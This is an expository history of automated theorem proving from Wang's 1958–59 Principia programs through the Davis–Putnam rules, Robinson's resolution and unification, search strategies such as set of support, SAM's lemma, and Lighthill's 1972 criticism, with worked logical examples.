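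Theorem 11.26 is the example from the first section about someone who likes everyone. With L(x, y) for "x likes y", the goal is ∃x∀y L(x, y) ⇒ ∀y∃x L(x, y), and the program proceeds as follows:

1. ∀y L(s, y) ⇒ ∀y∃x L(x, y). Here s is a name for the person who likes everyone.
2. L(s, 1) ⇒ ∀y∃x L(x, y). Since s likes everyone, any individual may go into blank 1.
3. L(s, 1) ⇒ ∃x L(x, t). The right-hand side has to hold for an arbitrary person t.
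4. L(s, 1) ⇒ L(2, t). Any individual who likes t may go into blank 2.

Putting t into blank 1 and s into blank 2 gives L(s, t) ⇒ L(s, t), which is valid.

The program tried the possible combinations of names one at a time, which could be slow. Theorem 11.21 has three blanks and three names, so there are 27 ways to fill the blanks. In the proof of theorem 11.501, the machine printed 15 lines in quick succession, paused for more than two minutes and then printed the rest. Wang noticed that a program could find the right combination directly by comparing the formulas on the two sides of the arrow.

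Program III looked for a single combination that made every final line valid, whereas the full decision procedure joins all the combinations with "or", so Program III could miss a theorem. For example, one half of theorem 11.57 is ∀x G(x) ⇒ ∀y∀z (G(y) ∧ G(z)), which leads to the two lines G(1) ⇒ G(y) and G(1) ⇒ G(z). Blank 1 would have to be y in the first line and z in the second, so no single combination makes both lines valid.

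Wang's remedy was to put the formula into "miniscope" form first, in which each quantifier covers only the part of the formula that depends on it. Here ∀y∀z (G(y) ∧ G(z)) becomes ∀y G(y) ∧ ∀z G(z). The "and" then splits the goal into two problems, each with its own blank. Wang had not got this part of the program working by the end of the summer.

Even so, Program III proved 139 of the 158 items in about an hour. Wang traced the other 19 to three causes:

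| Cause | Items |
|---|---|
| The program gave different names to the same quantifier when it came up in several branches | 8 |
| The program removed quantifiers before it had split the problem into simpler ones | 4 |
| The formula needed the miniscope step | 7 |

The first two were faults that he could correct with minor changes, and three simple rewriting rules were enough for the last seven items.

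The program printed a correct proof of theorem 13.3 that used only propositional rules. Whitehead and Russell had used theorems about quantifiers to prove it, so Wang at first suspected a mistake in the program. The theorem is (G(y) ∨ ¬G(y)) → ((G(x) ∨ ¬G(x)) ↔ (x = y ∨ x ≠ y)). All three parts have the form "A or not A", so the whole formula is a tautology.

### All the theorems in under nine minutes

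Wang continued the work in the summer of 1959 at Bell Laboratories in Murray Hill, New Jersey. His new program had about 3,200 instructions and combined the propositional and first-order parts. It divided each problem into as many independent subproblems as possible before dealing with the quantifiers, and it tried only the most promising substitutions for the variables. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this sort of strategy a heuristic, but Wang used it within a procedure that was already systematic.

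*Toward Mechanical Mathematics* did not appear until January 1960, by which time Wang had been able to add a note, dated 10 November 1959, that the machine had now proved all 158 items. He gave a fuller account in the first part of *Proving Theorems by Pattern Recognition*, published in April 1960. The figures in the two papers differ mainly because they count different things:

| Run | Problems | Proved | Time |
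|---|---|---|---|
| Program I, 1958 | About 220 propositional | All | 37 minutes with printed proofs; under 3 minutes of computing |
| Program III, 1958 | 158 with quantifiers or equality | 139 | About an hour |
| New program, note of November 1959 | The same 158 | All | About 4 minutes, including writing to tape |
| New program, paper of April 1960 | Both groups, "over 350" | All | 8.4 minutes |

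The two groups add up to about 378 items, which Wang described as "near 400" in one paper and "over 350" in the other. The propositional theorems took about 5 of the 8.4 minutes, and the rest took less than 4. Program I's time of 3 minutes on the propositional theorems left out input and output, and Wang could not determine how much of the new program's 5 minutes they took up, so the new program was not necessarily slower.

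Later accounts are less reliable. In *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, the computer scientist Stephen Cook credits Wang with 220 propositional theorems and "over 100" others, which understates the final result. Wang recalled in the 1980s that Program III had needed a few minutes for its share of the theorems, but he originally reported about an hour.

### How easy the theorems were

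Wang had guessed beforehand that the machine would need 20 hours for all the theorems, and he concluded that they were "far easier to prove than expected". Most of the 158 first-order items were easier than their membership in the AE fragment implies, since only seven needed the miniscope step and the new program had no complete procedure for the fragment. Wang later described the program as having one, but he wrote in his 1960 paper that it used a restricted method and that he had left the full one for later.

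A formula that Richard Goldberg of IBM had sent him illustrates the gap: ∀x G(x, u) ⇒ ∃w (G(y, w) ∧ G(z, w)). If G stands for "likes", the formula means that if everyone likes u, then there is someone whom both y and z like. That person is u. But the proof has to use the left-hand side twice, once for y and once for z, and narrowing the quantifiers does not help, because y and z have to like the same person. The new program returned this formula as undecided. So a program could prove every first-order theorem on the *Principia* list and still fail to prove a one-line theorem in the same decidable fragment.

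In the 1980s Wang drew the more hopeful conclusion that the result suggested most theorems mathematicians have discovered are among the easier ones to prove, even for a machine. The evidence for this is weak, because Whitehead and Russell were choosing tools for later chapters, and such tools tend to be simple. The list does support Wang's narrower point that an undecidable domain may contain quickly decidable parts that cover much of what people ask about it.

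He also tested the program on examples taken mainly from two logic textbooks, by Alonzo Church and Wilhelm Ackermann. He reported that his restricted method was enough for a clear majority of the examples in logic books, but that even the full AE method would cover only a very restricted class of the problems that interested him. The program would need several basic extensions before it could prove that the square root of 2 is irrational.

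### Beyond the AE fragment

One of the formulas the 1959 program left undecided was ∃x∀y∃z ((¬G(x, y) ∨ G(x, x)) ∨ (G(z, x) ∧ ¬G(z, y))). It is not a theorem, because it is false for the whole numbers if G means "is less than". For any x, if y is x + 1, then x is less than y, x is not less than itself, and every number less than x is also less than y. However, the formula is true in every finite domain, like the claim about relations in the first section.

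Wang had described a more general method for such formulas, a version of the Skolem and Herbrand procedure from the first section, which he called Q. Cut-free rules no longer guarantee that the search ends, because a proof may need the same "for all" statement many times, with a different individual each time, and no rule limits the number of repetitions. Wang had not programmed this method in 1958, and he noted that it would run forever on formulas like the one above.

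A method can be impractical even when a limit on the search is known. Wang's example was ∃x∀y∀z ((G(y, y) ∧ G(x, x)) → (G(z, x) ∧ G(z, z))). This formula belongs to another decidable class, for which Ackermann had calculated how many instances one must test before concluding that a formula is not a theorem. For this formula, the number is at least 2<sup>48</sup> − 1, or about 280 trillion.

Wang proposed to look for a pattern in the instances instead of testing them one by one. Each instance of this formula is false if G relates x, y and z each to itself but does not relate z to x. One can make the same choice for every instance without contradiction, so all of them can be false together and the formula is not a theorem. A domain of two things, each related only to itself, is a counterexample. This search for patterns was the "pattern recognition" in the title of his paper, but he had not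 yet included it in the program that produced the *Principia* results.

The second part of *Proving Theorems by Pattern Recognition* (Wang, 1961) was mostly theoretical. It gave a proof procedure for all of first-order logic and a partial solution for formulas that begin with ∃x∀y∃z, like the undecided one above. Wang expected to find a decision procedure for all such formulas. In the autumn of 1961, however, he and his colleagues A. S. Kahr and E. F. Moore reduced the decision problem for all of first-order logic to this class, so no such procedure exists. The AE fragment is decidable for any number of quantifiers, but three quantifiers in the order "there is", "for all", "there is" are enough to make the problem undecidable.

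## The resolution method, 1960 to 1965

A program for all of first-order logic has to use a semi-decision procedure. Wang had described one without programming it. Others programmed such procedures around 1960 and found that nearly all the computation went into useless substitutions. In 1965 J. A. Robinson, who had worked on the problem at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, published a rule of inference called resolution that computes the useful substitutions directly.

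### Proving a theorem by refuting its denial

Suppose that everyone has a parent. It follows that everyone has a grandparent. With P(x, y) for "y is a parent of x", the premise is ∀x∃y P(x, y) and the conclusion is ∀x∃y∃z (P(x, y) ∧ P(y, z)). A refutation procedure adds the denial of the conclusion to the premise and looks for a contradiction. Davis and Putnam (1960), in *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory*, prepared formulas in a way that many later provers adopted. For this example, the preparation has three steps:

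1. Deny the conclusion and move the "not" inwards, which gives ∃x∀y∀z (¬P(x, y) ∨ ¬P(y, z)). Someone has no grandparent.
2. Replace each "there is" with a name or a function. Let a be the person without a grandparent, and let f(x) be a parent of x.
3. Drop the "for all"s, because every remaining variable stands for anyone at all, and write the result as clauses. A clause is a disjunction of simple statements and negated simple statements.

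This leaves two clauses, P(x, f(x)) and ¬P(a, y) ∨ ¬P(y, z). They are slightly stronger than the original formulas because they include a particular function f, but the second step cannot create or remove a contradiction.

Herbrand's theorem, of 1930, states that a set of clauses is contradictory exactly when some finite set of its instances is contradictory in propositional logic. To form an instance, one replaces the variables with names built from the symbols in the clauses, here a, f(a), f(f(a)) and so on. The theorem is the mirror image of the method in the first section, which joined instances with "or" and looked for a tautology. In the present example three instances are enough:

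- P(a, f(a))
- P(f(a), f(f(a)))
- ¬P(a, f(a)) ∨ ¬P(f(a), f(f(a)))

If p stands for the first statement and q for the second, the three statements are p, q and "not p or not q", which cannot all be true. A first-order theorem can therefore be proved mechanically by generating instances and testing whether those generated so far contradict each other. Each test ends, but generating instances may go on forever.

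The theorem does not specify which instances a program should generate. If the program tries every combination of the names a, f(a) and f(f(a)), it produces three instances of the first clause and nine of the second, but only three of the twelve matter.

### Gilmore's program and the Davis–Putnam rules

Paul Gilmore's program for the IBM 704 (1960) was one of the first to follow this plan. It proved moderately complicated formulas in two minutes or less, and it was a decision procedure for a class of formulas that included all syllogisms. It failed to prove a theorem about two relations, F and G.

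The theorem states that one can choose x and y so that two conditions hold for every z. If F(x, y) is true, then so are F(y, z) and F(z, z). If F(x, y) and G(x, y) are both true, then so are G(x, z) and G(z, z).

Its denial has three clauses. With w as an abbreviation for f(x, y), they are:

1. F(x, y)
2. ¬F(y, w) ∨ ¬F(w, w) ∨ G(x, y)
3. ¬F(y, w) ∨ ¬F(w, w) ∨ ¬G(x, w) ∨ ¬G(w, w)

A person can see the contradiction fairly quickly. Clause 1 means that F holds between any two things, so every ¬F is false. Clause 2 then reduces to G(x, y), so G also holds between any two things, which contradicts clause 3.

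Gilmore's program ran for 21 minutes and generated seven instances of the three clauses together without finding a proof. The problem was its test for contradictions. The program multiplied the clauses out, as one multiplies brackets in algebra, into a list of alternatives, then checked whether every alternative contained some statement and its negation. Each instance of these three clauses produces 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 alternatives, so seven instances can produce 12<sup>7</sup>, or about 36 million, unless many cancel out.

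Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam kept the clauses as they were and simplified them with three rules:

- If a clause consists of p alone, p has to be true. Delete every clause that contains p, and delete ¬p from the others. If ¬p is also a clause by itself, the set is contradictory. The rule for a clause consisting of ¬p is similar.
- If p occurs only without a negation, or only with one, delete every clause that contains it.
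- Otherwise, eliminate p by pairing each clause that contains p with each clause that contains ¬p. For every pair p ∨ A and ¬p ∨ B, write A ∨ B, and then discard the original clauses.

Davis and Putnam refuted the denial of Gilmore's formula by hand in less than half an hour. They tested the first 10 instances, then 20, then 30, and found the contradiction at 30, though the first 25 were already contradictory. The first rule alone was enough. Every instance of clause 1 is a single statement, and eight of the first 25 instances remove a ¬F from other clauses.

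Davis and Putnam wrote that their method would not ordinarily lead to exponential growth, and they counted at most 2(R − 1) steps for R different statements. The number of steps stays within this limit, but their size can grow exponentially. If p occurs in ten clauses and ¬p in another ten, the third rule can replace these 20 clauses with 100. When George Logemann and Donald Loveland programmed the method, they found that this rule filled the memory too quickly. They replaced it with a rule that considers the cases "p is true" and "p is false" separately, and later programs for propositional problems also used the new rule.

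### Too many irrelevant instances

Davis, Logemann and Loveland (1962), in *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving*, reported that the new program, also for an IBM 704, proved Gilmore's formula in under two minutes. It had to generate about 60 instances because it produced them in a different order. It could handle 1,000 or 2,000 instances, where earlier programs had managed 10 or 20. The results still disappointed them, because they had hoped to prove some theorems of mathematical interest. The program could not prove that in a group, a left inverse is also a right inverse.

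The proof of this theorem takes a few lines and needs only seven instances of individual clauses. The program numbered the available names 1, 2, 3 and so on, and substituted them for the six variables, starting with the smallest totals. One necessary instance of the associative law used the numbers 2, 3, 1, 5, 1 and 3, which add up to 15. To reach it, the program would first have had to go through all 3,003 sequences of six positive whole numbers with a total of at most 14, but its memory was full after about 1,300.

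More memory would have made little difference. Davis and colleagues thought that storing tables on tape might quadruple the capacity, just enough for this problem, but writing the conclusion before the axioms would change the numbering and put the proof beyond even that capacity. For the theorem that uniform continuity implies continuity, the number of instances needed varied from 500 to 5,000 depending on the order of the punched cards.

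The same waste occurs on a smaller scale with Gilmore's formula, where seven of Davis and Putnam's 25 instances are enough for the contradiction. Davis and Putnam had assumed that the main obstacle was testing large collections of instances. In *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, Davis calls this view naive in retrospect. By 1962 he and his colleagues expected more from excluding irrelevant instances, and they referred readers to work by the logician Dag Prawitz.

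### Prawitz's equations

Prawitz proposed in 1960 to leave the variables in place until the program knew what to put there. For the grandparent example, a program could take two copies of the first clause, P(x, f(x)) and P(u, f(u)), and one copy of ¬P(a, y) ∨ ¬P(y, z). Multiplied out, they give two alternatives:

- P(x, f(x)) and P(u, f(u)) and ¬P(a, y)
- P(x, f(x)) and P(u, f(u)) and ¬P(y, z)

The clauses are contradictory if one substitution makes both alternatives contain a statement and its negation. The first alternative contains such a pair if P(a, y) is the same as P(x, f(x)), which requires x = a and y = f(x). The second contains one if P(y, z) is the same as P(u, f(u)), which requires u = y and z = f(u). The solution is x = a, y = f(a), u = f(a) and z = f(f(a)). These values produce only the three necessary instances. If no solution exists, the program adds more copies of the clauses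 and tries again.

This is a simplified version, because Prawitz searched for proofs instead of refutations and did not begin by introducing functions. Herbrand's thesis already contained similar equations.

*The Early History of Automated Deduction* credits Prawitz with the idea on which most later progress depended, but his procedure was still impractical because it multiplied out the clauses, as Gilmore's program did. The number of alternatives became enormous for all but the simplest problems. In 1963 Davis suggested combining Prawitz's substitutions with the clauses that he and Putnam had used. Doug McIlroy of Bell Laboratories wrote a program based on this suggestion, and Peter Hinman corrected and improved it. The program still needed a separate test for contradictions, and the user had to specify in advance how many copies of each clause the proof would use.

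### From Robinson's first program to resolution

In the summer of 1961 Robinson wrote GAMMA I, a program that generated instances and tested them by the Davis–Putnam method. In *A General Theorem-Proving Program for the IBM 704* (1961), he reported that the program worked well on some problems, including some in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. But he warned that most problems of strong mathematical interest needed more steps than the fastest machine ever likely to exist could perform in a reasonable time.

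In a 1963 paper, Robinson described a program in which the user chose the names to substitute whenever the simplest rule failed. He conjectured that finding these names was the really creative part of constructing a proof. In *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965), he imagined an all-knowing demon that would take over the user's role and supply the right names for any set of clauses. Simulating the demon on a computer seemed out of the question, but he thought that resolution came close to doing so.

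Robinson also questioned the assumption that rules of inference should be simple. Logicians had kept them simple so that a person could see at a glance that each step was correct. But a rule only has to be sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and a mechanical method has to be able to check each use of it. If a machine takes the steps, a single step can involve a great deal of computation.

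### Unification

The computation inside each resolution step is unification. Robinson's algorithm, for two expressions, runs as follows:

1. Compare the expressions from left to right. If they are identical, stop with success. Otherwise, take the complete parts that begin at the first difference.
2. If one of these parts is a variable that does not occur in the other, replace that variable with the other part throughout both expressions, and go back to step 1.
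3. If neither part is a variable, or the variable occurs inside the other part, stop. No substitution can make the expressions identical.

P(x, f(x)) and P(a, y) first differ at x and a. Replacing x with a gives P(a, f(a)) and P(a, y), which differ at f(a) and y. Replacing y with f(a) makes the expressions identical. The algorithm always stops because each replacement removes one of a finite number of variables.

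"Most general" means that the substitution restricts the variables only as much as unification requires. For example, substituting a for both x and y, and f(a) for z, unifies P(x, f(x)) with P(y, z). The algorithm instead substitutes y for x and f(y) for z, leaving y unspecified. Robinson proved that whenever two expressions can be unified, the algorithm finds a unifying substitution from which every other follows by further substitution. A program can therefore delay choosing specific values for variables without losing any solutions.

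Step 2 prevents endless replacement by not allowing a variable to be replaced with an expression that contains it. For example, P(x, x) and P(y, f(y)) do not unify, because once x and y are the same, the algorithm has to match y with f(y), which contains y.

### The resolution rule

To resolve two clauses, a program renames their variables so that the clauses have none in common. It then picks a statement in one clause and a negated statement in the other, and unifies them. It applies the resulting substitution to both clauses, deletes the matching pair, and joins whatever is left with "or". The result is called a resolvent.

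Without variables, the rule derives A ∨ B from p ∨ A and ¬p ∨ B. This is sound because if p is false then A must be true, and if p is true then B must be true. Davis and Putnam's third rule already contained this step, and A. Blake had proposed it in a 1937 dissertation. Two of the Logic Theorist's methods are special cases of the rule when their formulas are written as clauses. Modus ponens derives q from p and ¬p ∨ q, and chaining derives ¬p ∨ r from ¬p ∨ q and ¬q ∨ r.

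The grandparent theorem takes two resolution steps:

1. P(x, f(x)). Everyone has a parent.
2. ¬P(a, y) ∨ ¬P(y, z). The person a has no grandparent.
3. ¬P(f(a), z). From lines 1 and 2, with a for x and f(a) for y. This cancels P(a, f(a)) against its negation.
4. The empty clause. From lines 1 and 3, with f(a) for x and f(f(a)) for z. This cancels P(f(a), f(f(a))) against its negation and leaves nothing.

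A clause is true only if at least one of its parts is true, so a clause with no parts is false. Lines 1 and 2 therefore cannot both be true, which proves the theorem. The two substitutions also show that the grandparent is f(f(a)), the parent of a's parent. The refutation uses the same three instances as before, but the program did not have to generate the other nine.

The full rule can also cancel several statements at once if one substitution makes them identical. Robinson's example was a theorem about a system with an associative multiplication in which the equations x·a = b and a·y = b always have solutions. The theorem states that such a system has a right identity, an element e for which c·e = c whatever c is. With Q(x, y, z) for x·y = z, the associative law provides this clause:

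¬Q(x, y, u) ∨ ¬Q(y, z, v) ∨ ¬Q(x, v, w) ∨ Q(u, z, w)

The existence of solutions to the first equation provides Q(g(s, t), s, t), where g(s, t) is the element that gives t when multiplied by s. The refutation takes three steps:

1. Unify the first and third parts of the associative law with Q(g(s, t), s, t). Cancelling both leaves ¬Q(s, z, s) ∨ Q(t, z, t), which means that if s·z = s for one element s, then t·z = t for every element t.
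2. The denial of the theorem is ¬Q(k(x), x, k(x)), which means that for every x, some element k(x) changes when multiplied by x. Resolving this with the previous result gives ¬Q(s, x, s), so s·x is never equal to s.
3. The existence of solutions to the second equation provides Q(s, h(s, t), t). With s for t, this gives s·h(s, s) = s, and the empty clause follows.

The first step replaces several lines of an ordinary proof, and few readers could confirm it at a glance. Robinson used this example to show what he meant by a rule suited to machines rather than people.

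### What the completeness theorem guarantees

Robinson proved that a finite set of clauses is contradictory if and only if repeated resolution produces the empty clause. A program that keeps forming all possible resolvents therefore finds a refutation whenever one exists.

He began with clauses that contain no variables. Only finitely many clauses can be made from the statements in them, so resolution must eventually stop producing new ones. If it stops without producing the empty clause, one can assign truth values to the statements one at a time, making each statement true unless that would make some clause false.

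This could fail only if making p true would falsify one clause and making it false would falsify another. Every other part of those two clauses would then already be false, and so would their resolvent, which consists of those parts. But the resolvent is also in the set and is not empty, so the assignment would have falsified a clause before it reached p. The assignment therefore never falsifies a clause, so it makes all the clauses true and the set is not contradictory.

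Robinson extended this result to clauses with variables by showing that any resolvent of two instances is an instance of a resolvent of the original clauses. Herbrand's theorem supplies a contradictory set of instances, and each step in refuting them has a more general counterpart. The last step produces the empty clause, and its counterpart must do the same, because substitution cannot turn any other clause into the empty clause.

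The theorem does not guarantee that the procedure stops when there is no contradiction. Robinson's example has two clauses, Q(a) and ¬Q(x) ∨ Q(f(x)). If a stands for 0, f(x) for the number after x, and Q(x) for "x is a whole number", the clauses mean that 0 is a whole number and that the number after any whole number is another. Resolution produces Q(f(a)), Q(f(f(a))) and so on without end. Church's theorem of 1936 implies that every correct and complete procedure runs forever on some inputs.

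Resolution does stop in some cases where simple enumeration would not. One is the non-theorem from the first section, "if everyone likes someone, then someone likes everyone", whose denial consists of L(x, f(x)) and ¬L(y, g(y)). Unification fails because f and g are different functions, so there are no resolvents, and the program can report at once that the formula is not a theorem.

The completeness theorem does not limit the time or memory that a refutation may take. Nor does it mean that resolution can derive every consequence of a set of clauses. From p alone, for example, resolution cannot derive p ∨ q, although it can refute p together with the denial of p ∨ q. Resolution also proves only what follows from the axioms the user has supplied, so it does not get around Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

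### Why one rule looked like a general solution

In principle, resolution could prove any theorem in any theory with first-order axioms. A programmer did not need different rules for algebra and geometry, or a separate test for propositional contradictions. In 1961, Robinson had described the procedure behind GAMMA I as one for seeking a proof of any theorem in any formally axiomatised theory. Resolution kept this generality and removed the enumeration that had made the earlier procedure impractical.

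Robinson did not think it very important that a single rule was enough. He cared more about avoiding the vast sets of instances. In one of his examples, two clauses yield the empty clause in a single resolution step, but a program that enumerated instances could not feasibly have reached the necessary ones.

Others soon applied resolution outside mathematics. Green (1969), in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, used first-order logic as the language of a question-answering system and resolution as its only deductive mechanism. Such a system can answer "who is a's grandparent?" by proving that a grandparent exists and reading the answer from the substitution in the proof. *The Early History of Automated Deduction* later described the publication of Robinson's paper as the event that best marked the subject's coming of age.

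But the general claim depended on suitable axioms. Davis and Putnam had pointed out in 1960 that proving theorems of "genuine" mathematics first required short, finite sets of axioms for its various branches. Equality was another difficulty. A program could treat it as an ordinary relation with its own axioms, or avoid it by using a relation such as Q(x, y, z). Special rules for equations came later.

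The order in which a program should resolve its clauses also remained open. Robinson wrote that forming all possible resolvents would be very inefficient, and he proposed some principles for deleting clauses:

- Delete a clause if one of its parts cannot cancel against anything in the other clauses. This disposes of the two clauses about whole numbers. Nothing in the first clause can cancel Q(f(x)) in the second, so the second clause goes. Q(a) then has nothing to cancel against and goes too. No clauses remain, so the program stops and reports that there is no contradiction.
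- Delete a clause if another clause makes it redundant. For example, P(x, f(x)) makes P(a, f(a)) ∨ R redundant, whatever R is.
- If a resolvent makes one of the clauses it came from redundant, put the resolvent in that clause's place.

With these principles, Gilmore's formula takes seven steps. F(x, y) cancels each of the four ¬Fs in turn, and each shortened clause replaces the longer one. The second clause is now G(x, y), which cancels ¬G(x, w) in the third. F(x, y) has nothing left to cancel, so the program deletes it. The remaining clauses, G(x, y) and ¬G(w, w), resolve to the empty clause. Users soon found that on harder problems, resolution could generate many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof.

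## Search growth and the limits of resolution provers, 1965 to 1980

Although resolution is complete, it can produce so many useless clauses that a prover fails to find even a short proof. Between 1965 and 1980 some researchers looked for ways to restrict resolution while keeping it complete, and others gave up on uniform search.

### How fast a search grows

If a program has three choices at each step, there are 9 sequences of two steps and 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of 20 steps. Because 3<sup>6</sup> is 729, a machine a thousand times faster reaches only about six steps deeper in the same time. With ten choices at each step, it reaches three steps deeper.

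In resolution the number of choices also increases during the search, because each new clause can resolve with earlier ones. Suppose a prover starts with 10 clauses and every pair has exactly one resolvent. After one round of forming all the resolvents it has 55 clauses, after two rounds 1,495, after three about 1.1 million and after four about 620 billion. A machine that could just finish the third round would have to be over half a million times faster to finish the fourth in the same time. Real clauses are less regular, since many pairs do not resolve and others resolve in several ways.

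### Set of support

Larry Wos and his colleagues at Argonne tested their provers on textbook theorems in group theory. One of these states that if every element of a group multiplied by itself gives the identity e, then the order of multiplication never matters. The denial says that for some a and b, a·b = c but b·a is not c. The refutation is short:

1. a·c = b, because a·(a·b) = (a·a)·b = e·b.
2. b·c = a, because (a·c)·c = a·(c·c) = a·e.
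3. b·a = c, because b·(b·c) = (b·b)·c = e·c. This contradicts the denial.

A prover that forms all resolvents does much more than this. If Q(x, y, z) means x·y = z, the associative law takes two clauses of four literals each. There are twelve ways to resolve these clauses with each other or with copies of themselves by cancelling one pair of literals, and each produces a clause of six literals. The new clauses can then be resolved with each other, and none of them contains a, b or c.

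In 1965 Wos, Daniel Carson and George Robinson (not the J. A. Robinson who introduced resolution) published the set-of-support strategy, which forbids the prover to resolve two axioms with each other. The user divides the clauses into the axioms and the set of support, which contains the clauses from the denial of the theorem. Every resolvent joins the set of support, so every derived clause descends from the denial. Bonacina (2022), in *Set of Support, Demodulation, Paramodulation*, explains that the axioms of a mathematical theory are consistent, so their consequences alone can never produce the contradiction the prover seeks.

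The strategy is complete if the clauses outside the set of support are consistent. If the user leaves a contradiction among them, the prover may never find it. Even when the strategy is complete, it can make the prover repeat work. Steps 1 and 3 above are both instances of the rule x·(x·y) = y, which follows from the axioms and the assumption that x·x = e. If the axioms and this assumption are all outside the set of support, the prover cannot derive the general rule and has to derive each instance separately. In a longer proof this duplication can be considerable.

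The set-of-support strategy suited programs that searched large collections of facts, because it made them start from the question instead of the facts. In *Paramodulation and Set of Support* (1968), Wos and Robinson reported that its use was growing and gave Green's question-answering system as an example.

### Subsumption and short clauses

Robinson's 1965 paper had already proposed subsumption, which deletes any clause that a more general one makes redundant. Wos later wrote that subsumption should count as a more important contribution than resolution itself. Subsumption discards no information, but the prover has to compare each new clause with the ones it has kept.

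According to Bonacina, a prover should check whether an old clause makes a new one redundant before using the new clause to delete old ones. Otherwise an endless series of equivalent clauses can replace one another, and the prover never takes the steps that lead to the contradiction.

A resolution prover searches for the empty clause, but resolvents tend to be longer than their parents. If one parent is a unit clause, which contains a single literal, the resolvent is shorter than the other parent. Wos, Carson and George Robinson therefore had their prover take such steps before any others, a strategy they called unit preference. All three steps of the group theory proof can be done this way, by resolving literals of the associative law against unit clauses until one literal is left.

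A prover that always prefers single statements can miss a proof. Robinson's clauses about whole numbers, Q(a) and ¬Q(x) ∨ Q(f(x)), produce single statements forever. Suppose the input also contains p ∨ q, p ∨ ¬q, ¬p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q, which cannot all be true. The prover would never get to them, because there would always be another single statement to derive first. Otter, a later Argonne prover, avoided this by taking the oldest waiting clause instead of the best one at regular intervals.

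Wos also suggested two limits that are not guaranteed to preserve completeness. One excludes clauses with more than a fixed number of parts, and the other excludes clauses derived beyond a fixed depth. A limit of four parts would remove all twelve resolvents derived from the associative law but leave the group theory proof intact. For another theorem, the same limit might remove the only proof. Researchers usually proved that a method was complete and then ran an incomplete version of it, which Bonacina says is still standard practice.

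### SAM's lemma

The period's best-known new theorem came from a program that worked with a mathematician. In *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics* (1967), Bennett, Easton and colleagues described five programs, SAM I to SAM V, built to achieve results that neither a person nor a machine could alone. SAM II left the whole search for a proof to the user and only checked the steps and worked out their consequences. By SAM V, which ran on a PDP-6 computer with a display screen, a routine called AUTO-LOGIC could do much of the searching.

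AUTO-LOGIC worked on clauses, much as a resolution prover does. It could refute the denial of a given formula, or it could derive consequences from a set of clauses without a particular goal, in case some of them interested the user. It simplified each new clause and spent a limited time trying to prove it by refuting its negation. If it succeeded, it discarded the clause as trivial.

SAM's lemma is about modular lattices. A lattice has two operations, ∪ and ∩, that obey some of the laws of union and intersection. For example, the lines and planes through a fixed point in space, together with the point itself (0) and the whole space (1), form a lattice. In this lattice, x ∩ y is what x and y have in common, and x ∪ y is the smallest member that contains both. A lattice is modular if x ∪ (y ∩ z) = (x ∪ y) ∩ z whenever x lies within z. A complement of x is an element y for which x ∪ y = 1 and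 x ∩ y = 0, and an element may have several complements.

Let r be any complement of a ∪ b, and s any complement of a ∩ b. The lemma states that

(r ∪ (s ∩ a)) ∩ (r ∪ (s ∩ b)) = r.

A person can prove it in three steps:

1. By the modular law, the left-hand side equals r ∪ ((s ∩ a) ∩ (r ∪ (s ∩ b))).
2. Since s ∩ a lies within a ∪ b, only the part of r ∪ (s ∩ b) within a ∪ b matters. The modular law makes that part (s ∩ b) ∪ (r ∩ (a ∪ b)), which is just s ∩ b, because r ∩ (a ∪ b) = 0.
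3. This leaves r ∪ (s ∩ a ∩ b), which is r, because s ∩ (a ∩ b) = 0.

The lemma is not hard to prove once someone has stated it. James Guard and his colleagues reported in 1969 that SAM V had derived it automatically, and that the mathematician using the program saw that the answer to an open question in lattice theory followed easily from it. The mathematician had also chosen the axioms and the area to explore, and had to judge which theorems mattered, a task Wang had found hard to mechanise. These contributions make it harder to claim that the lemma fulfilled Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would produce an important new theorem.

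A later run shows how much searching the lemma takes even when the program is given the statement to prove. Netlib (1988), a public library of mathematical software, includes its output. The program was an early version of Otter that used set of support, subsumption and hyperresolution, which combines several cancellations into one step and does not keep the intermediate clauses.

| Clauses in the 1988 run | Number |
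|---|---|
| Supplied by the user | 31 |
| Generated | 20,182 |
| Discarded by subsumption | 19,882 |
| Kept | 300 |
| Derived clauses in the finished proof | 20 |

Otter generated about a thousand clauses for every one it needed. Subsumption kept the memory almost empty, but it could only remove clauses after the program had spent time generating them. Hyperresolution took 172 of the 223 seconds. A prover of the late 1960s ran on a slower machine and used less developed strategies.

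### Lighthill's criticism

In 1972 the applied mathematician James Lighthill surveyed artificial intelligence for the Science Research Council, which funded most British university science. After two months on the subject, he found disappointment in nearly every part of it. He singled out one general cause, a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. The council published his survey with replies from specialists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973).

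Theorem proving was one of Lighthill's examples. He wrote that the completeness theorem for first-order logic had inspired great optimism around 1960, and that the combinatorial explosion had disappointed these hopes by "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He thought programs succeeded only when programmers had built in a large amount of human knowledge about the problem, as with DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry. He considered this dependence a serious setback for the more ambitious claims about artificial intelligence.

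The arithmetic supports Lighthill on uniform search, but his account of the details was weaker. He described resolution as finding a common instance of two statements, which is unification and only part of the rule. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described the explosion in 1957. McCarthy conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. He also thought Lighthill had overlooked the research problem of how to represent knowledge in a program at all. On that view, finding out how to supply the knowledge a program needed was part of the work, so the need for it was not a setback.

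According to an overview added to a later copy, the *Lighthill Report* caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in artificial intelligence for almost a decade.

### The case for domain knowledge

Some critics within the field also wanted to replace uniform search. In 1969, Carl Hewitt at MIT introduced PLANNER, a language for writing knowledge as procedures. A resolution prover could use "A implies B" in any direction and at any time. A PLANNER programmer instead wrote either "to establish B, try to establish A" or "whenever A becomes known, record B", and could recommend which procedures to try first. Hewitt and his colleagues argued that people usually know how a fact will be useful, and that a uniform prover discards this knowledge and then has to search for it.

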